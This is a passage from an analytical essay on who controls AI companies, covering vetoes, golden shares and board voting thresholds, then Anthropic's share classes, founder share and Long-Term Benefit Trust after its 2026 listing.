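Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that a government which profits from AI companies will stop regulating them properly. It cites Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and doesn't seem to have made them greener. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that if the government pursued the same agenda in every AI boardroom, competitors could end up coordinating, although the Sanders bill forbids this.

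A golden share avoids Schneier's objection because it pays nothing, but it doesn't avoid R Street's. The government may also need one less than it seems, because it can already block some releases as a regulator. SiliconANGLE reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models in the summer of 2026 and lifted them days later.

### What a veto can't do

A veto only lets its holder block proposed changes. The holder can stop a company from selling itself or releasing a model, but can't make the company's leader test the model, fund safety research or switch off a system that is already running.

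A carefully drafted veto can sometimes keep a company doing something. U.S. Steel's Granite City plant was already running, so a veto over closing it had much the same effect as an order to keep making steel. A veto over closing safety teams could likewise have preserved OpenAI's in 2024. But a leader could keep such a team on the payroll and give it no computing power, much as U.S. Steel planned to pay workers at an idle plant.

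Another solution is to make permission expire. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI agent have a named owner and a date on which it stops unless renewed. Anyone whose consent is required for renewal can then stop the agent simply by withholding it.

The veto holder must also find out in time. If the holder learns of 60% of bad releases before they happen and objects to 80% of those, the veto stops only 48% of bad releases, even if the company always obeys. The workers in Granite City heard about the closure before Lutnick did, but he still had about two months before production was due to stop. A veto holder who learns that a company published a model's weights an hour ago is too late to block the release.

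In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention the rule, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The plan was weak because somebody would first have had to decide that a technology was dangerous, and the people best placed to judge were those who wanted to release it.

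Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control an AI system only if they have information, authority, independence and time. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about two months to understand the first warning signs, and a veto would have been useless until it did. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an outside supervisor who can stop a short, published list of actions, such as training runs above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a test environment. They found no leading laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company.

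Even a veto holder who knows enough to act may hesitate. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers. It never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Overruling a controller when everyone else disagrees

In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an override that would have required everyone else, perhaps including a wider board, to disagree with Musk. Under that rule, a wider board would have weakened the check, because more people would have had to disagree with him.

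Suppose that each of the other directors independently opposes a bad decision with probability 0.8. The chance that all n of them oppose it is 0.8ⁿ. With three directors it is 51%, and with eleven it is about 9%. Under a two-thirds rule, three directors need two votes and eleven need eight, and the chances are much better:

3 directors: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 90%

11 directors: the chance of 8, 9, 10 or 11 opposing votes = 22% + 30% + 24% + 9% = 84% (after rounding)

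Directors also make the opposite mistake of opposing good decisions. If each does so with probability 0.2, the rules compare as follows. In the first row, every director has a personal veto.

| Votes needed to stop a decision | Bad decisions stopped: 3 directors | 11 directors | Good decisions stopped: 3 directors | 11 directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | Nearly 100% | 49% | 91% |
| Two-thirds | 90% | 84% | 10% | 0.02% |
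| All | 51% | 9% | 0.8% | Nearly 0% |

On a board of eleven directors, an override that requires a two-thirds vote stops most of the controller's bad decisions and almost none of the good ones. If the override required a unanimous vote, it would hardly ever succeed.

Real directors aren't independent, because they read the same papers and listen to each other. Suppose that half the time they all follow one briefing and vote alike, still opposing a bad decision with probability 0.8. For eleven directors, unanimity then succeeds 44% of the time and the two-thirds rule 82%. Agreement helps unanimity because a lone dissenter is less likely to spoil the result. But the controller may write the briefing. If the controller hides the problem so well that directors who follow the briefing oppose the decision only 30% of the time, the figures fall to 19% and 57%, and changing the threshold can't make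 up for the bad information.

Directors' loyalty to the person who appointed them is an even bigger problem. Under Musk's plan of September 2017, he would have appointed four directors, and the board might have grown to twelve. If he had taken one of the four seats himself, three of the eleven other directors would have been his appointees. If those three had always supported him, a unanimous override would have been impossible, and a two-thirds override would have needed all eight remaining directors, which had a 17% chance of happening. If the rule had counted only those eight and required six of them, the chance would have been 80%. The founders therefore needed to decide which directors counted as "everyone else" before they argued about how many of them had to agree.

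They would also have had to stop Musk from replacing those directors before they voted, and to decide what would happen after the vote. An override that only cancels a decision works like a late veto, and it can't recall a model that people have already copied. An override that lets the directors choose a different policy goes further, because they then decide that question in the controller's place.

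### Deadlock, hold-up and the power of the veto holder

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a "no-go" from any station holds a rocket launch. Giving every director a similar veto makes sense only if mistakes do far more harm than delays.

Suppose a company with three outside directors considers 100 releases, five of which are bad. If any one director can block a release, the board delays about 46 good releases and lets through 0.04 bad ones on average. Under a two-thirds rule, it delays about 10 good ones and lets through 0.52 bad ones. Individual vetoes are worth the extra delays only if a bad release does more than about 76 times as much harm as delaying a good one. That could easily be true of publishing the weights of a model that helps people make weapons, but it is unlikely to be true of an ordinary product update. If rivals keep working during a delay, the delay also does more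 harm and may make nobody safer.

A veto holder can also charge for consent, which economists call hold-up. In Hart and Moore's example, a chef won't learn a new cuisine if a skipper's consent is also needed, because splitting the gain three ways leaves him too little. Similarly, a company may never start preparing a merger if several outsiders can each demand a share of the gain. The company can reduce this problem by granting few vetoes and giving them to people who can't accept anything in return for their consent.

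Governments can also demand something in return for consent. Nvidia and AMD, which needed licences to export certain chips to China, agreed in 2025 to pay the Trump administration 15% of their sales of those chips, as Paoli reported. A president with a golden share in an AI company might want something other than money, such as early access to a model or a change in how it answers political questions. The president's only formal power would be to refuse consent, but a company that badly needed it might agree to a great deal. The U.S. Steel charter names one man, so a similar share in an AI company could give one politician some of the power over AGI that Brockman and Sutskever didn't want one shareholder to have.

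## How Anthropic combines founder votes, a trust and staff votes

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it divided control among three groups. Seven founders share a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, a trust elects most of the directors, and staff vote on a few specified matters. Nobody has the power that Musk has at SpaceX. Some of these rights pass to others when people leave.

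### Five classes of shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the public offering at about $81 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time, and the underwriters' extra shares took the total to nearly $120 billion.

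Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, calls the company's structure "novel" and describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
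| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, always has 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. If the Class A holders have 10 billion votes, its founder share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the founder share's votes double too. Musk's percentage at SpaceX, by contrast, would fall if that company issued enough new shares.

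The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 10% of the company between them before the offering. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2%. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could keep their say over the founder share even after giving away 98% of their stake. The seven founders could then have most of the general votes while owning about 0.2% of the company.

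This weakens one of the usual restraints on a controlling shareholder. With a combined 2% stake, the founders would lose only $20 million for every billion dollars of value they destroyed, whereas Musk would lose about $460 million at SpaceX. But the founders would also gain little by putting profit ahead of safety, which may matter more at an AI company.

The largest outside investors have almost no formal power. Zinner reports that after the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an October exhibit capped Amazon's stake at 12%, so either the cap doesn't count every share or Anthropic has relaxed it. The seven companies in the private sale, which included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also received Class N shares. A Class N share generally gains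 a vote when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

These investors have more influence through their contracts. For example, Google has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion if certain conditions are met, according to Zinner. A supplier with that kind of right can make Anthropic's leaders listen without a vote, though there is no public evidence that any supplier has used such a right to press for a particular decision.

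### The trust and its directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. People who had helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company saw it as "a kind of modest experiment".

The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages, depending on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Since February 2026 it has been able to elect four of the seven directors.

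The trust hasn't always had the board majority it has a right to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the trust's four directors as Kreps, Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan joined in April and Kreps left in May, so all four served together for little more than a month. The trust still hadn't replaced Kreps on 7 October.

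While his seat was empty, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by the shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Amodei could have won a vote that set one group against the other.

According to Zinner, the final prospectus keeps the trust's four seats but requires an additional approval for one of them. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, and if someone withheld the approval for long enough, the board could be evenly divided again.

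Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, but must tell the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic has the same exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules as SpaceX. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, a seat on the committee. The founders can't choose the trustees, but through her at least one founder will hear about a new trustee in advance.

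The trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can't forbid the release of a model they think is too dangerous, but they can advise the company and persuade or replace the directors they elected. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gave the trustees a chance to act before a transfer they couldn't reverse.

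### When one founder disagrees with the others

Founder LLC's seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that the group leaves out Mann, although the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. A co-founder must therefore belong to the LLC to vote the founder share.

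Suppose one of the seven wants to merge Anthropic with another company and the other six object. The six have a majority in the LLC, so they vote the founder share against the merger, and it fails. If the seventh founder resigns in protest, the remaining six still need four votes to agree and have six, so the resignation only removes a dissenter.

This also applies to Dario Amodei, who runs the company. He votes the shares of two charities as well as his own, but those are Class A votes and can't outweigh the founder share.

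A closer split gives the founders more reason to think about who might leave. If four founders favour the merger and three oppose it, the four control the founder share. If one of the four then leaves, the remaining six are tied. When the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 60% of the founder share's votes do too, so the public shareholders effectively decide. Amodei's extra Class A votes could then affect the result.

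Now suppose that only three of the seven founders favour the merger and four oppose it. If two opponents resign, the three supporters become a majority of the remaining five and control the founder share. Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice, and here it does so by changing the result of the vote as well as by removing people who would have argued against the merger.

As founders leave, the number who must agree falls from four to three, and then to two when only three are left. Two people, possibly the Amodei siblings, might eventually control most of the general votes. No founder could do so alone, because the founder share ends if fewer than three of the seven remain. The founder share therefore meets Brockman and Sutskever's main demand, that no single person should have absolute control, at least for shareholder votes.

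### When the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose the founders want to release a new model and the trustees think it needs another three months of testing. If all seven board seats are filled and the trust's four directors vote together, they can delay the release. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, which SpaceX's directors can't do to Musk. The founders could elect three directors who opposed both decisions, but the trust's four would outvote them.

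The founders would still have most of the general votes. They could vote down a merger or a charter change that the trust's directors wanted, so the trust couldn't use its board majority to restructure the company without their consent.

Their other option would be to weaken or remove the trust. They can't do this with the founder share alone, since its votes don't count in electing the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This fits other descriptions of the staff's Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says they carry votes on "specified protections".

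"Overrule" probably has a narrow meaning here. Staff vote only on limited matters, so a joint vote is more likely a way to change the trust's powers than to reverse a board decision about a particular model. Even so, a trustee who knows that the founders and staff can change the trust's powers may avoid provoking them.

One earlier report put the vote needed to remove the trust at 85%, but that can't have been the whole rule. Under the charter in force in early October, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops concluded that any way of removing an unwilling trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Fortune (2026), reporting on a legal paper in June, likewise described a supermajority of investors that could terminate the trust.

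The listing then changed who votes. If an 85% rule applied to today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the Class A votes. A joint vote of the founders and staff, by contrast, doesn't require persuading public shareholders. Mowshowitz's account is the better guide to the listed company because it is based on the newer filing, and the 85% figure shouldn't be applied to that company.

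A staff vote could make the trust either safer or weaker. If the founders need the staff's approval to remove the trust, employees who want to keep it can stay and vote no. They don't need to find other jobs, give up unvested shares or convince anyone that they would resign. The staff also keep their vote when any one employee leaves.

But staff may well prefer the founders. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so even a rule requiring the consent of 90% of employees wouldn't have protected the directors who dismissed him. Anthropic's staff also own a lot of its shares. If the trust's directors delayed an important model and the share price fell, many employees would have a financial reason to side with founders who wanted to release it. The staff vote could then give legal force to a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced.

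### After most of the founders leave

The founder share stays at its full 50.1% as founders leave, provided at least three of the seven remain in the LLC. Once a fifth founder leaves, the share ends if the number stays below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. The rule counts only the original seven, so a founder couldn't preserve the share by leaving it to an heir.

The Class A holders would then have the whole general vote, including the power to elect three directors. The trust would still elect four, but it would no longer have to deal with a group of founders who held a majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That seems right in practice, provided the trustees keep those four seats filled.

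The end of the founder share also changes how the board is elected. Directors would serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. A billionaire who bought most of the Class A shares might need three years to win all the seats they elect, and still wouldn't get the trust's four seats. KSL notes that big American companies have mostly abandoned staggered elections because staggering makes boards less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic wants staggered elections as protection against a takeover when its founders are no longer there to resist one.

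| Who leaves | What the rules do | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | The other six still need four votes to direct the founder share | None, unless the founders were closely divided |
| Two to four founders | The number who must agree falls to three, then two | Each remaining founder gains influence |
| Five founders | The founder share ends after 90 days | Class A holders take over the general vote |
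| A trustee | The other trustees choose a successor | None, if they choose someone with similar views |
| A director elected by the trust | The trust chooses a replacement | The trust may lack a majority until it does |
| An employee | The remaining staff keep their Class E votes | Usually just removes a dissenter |

Any five founders could therefore end founder control by leaving the LLC together, even if the other two objected. The remaining two would lose their votes, although the five who left would also have to give up their own power. Brockman and Sutskever would have had a much weaker threat against Musk, because he would have kept his votes if they had accepted his terms and later resigned.

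The rule counts members of the LLC, so a founder's resignation from Anthropic affects the founder share only if the founder also loses LLC membership. Popular AI's phrase "continuing founders" and Mowshowitz's summary both suggest that founders who resign do lose it.

The share has no end date, so the founders would keep control of the general vote for as long as at least three of them stayed. It also doesn't depend on what Anthropic's AI can do. If at least three founders are still there when the company builds AGI, they will have the same votes as when it listed.

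### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic writes in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect them from outside shareholder pressure, and that its leaders had never had extra votes. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

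Shareholder pressure is a problem for a company that may need to delay a profitable model. But outside shareholders couldn't have taken over Anthropic's board even without the founder share, because the trust already elected four of the seven directors. The founder share adds control over the other three seats and over decisions that need a shareholder vote. The best argument for it is that trustees can also make mistakes. If the trust replaced its directors with incompetent ones or tried to sell the company, people who know Anthropic well would resist.

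Some evidence also suggests that founder control doesn't hurt investors in the early years. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Three years is too short to settle the matter, since the premium that Cremers and colleagues found for dual-class companies disappeared later.

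The filing warns public shareholders, who hold Class A stock, that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, emphasises that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders. Popular AI also objects on behalf of people who use Claude, because a small group's views on safety and acceptable use may shape the model for years. That objection is stronger than the shareholders' complaint, since investors could read the terms and decline to buy, but people affected by a dangerous model wouldn't get a choice.

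Other critics doubt that the trust is independent or strong enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* asked who held the voting shares that could rewrite the trust's rules. Anthropic's Brian Israel had said that Amazon's and Google's votes would not count towards the supermajority. This prevents two powerful business partners from removing the trust, but it also lowers the proportion of all shares needed to do so. If 28% of the shares don't count, a supermajority of 85% of the rest is only about 61% of the total.

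These doubts were hard to answer because the rules were secret. In early October, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could appoint. Anthropic says its purpose is to benefit humanity, so it has a weak case for hiding who can remove the trust meant to protect that purpose.

Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. Bernanke and Fontaine may be very good at judging whether an executive is trustworthy, but if the founders tell them that a model is safe, they will need their own experts to check. The board has a safety and risk committee, but its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, whose backgrounds are in medicine, business and government.

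Nobody outside Anthropic has yet seen the structure handle a serious dispute. The trust has not publicly removed a director or opposed the founders, and the founder share was only a few weeks old in early December 2026. The closest evidence is the trust's slowness to replace Kreps. Trustees who expected a conflict with the founders would probably have filled the seat sooner, because while it was empty they could lose a tied vote to Dario Amodei. They may have trusted Amodei enough to take more time to find a good director before the listing.
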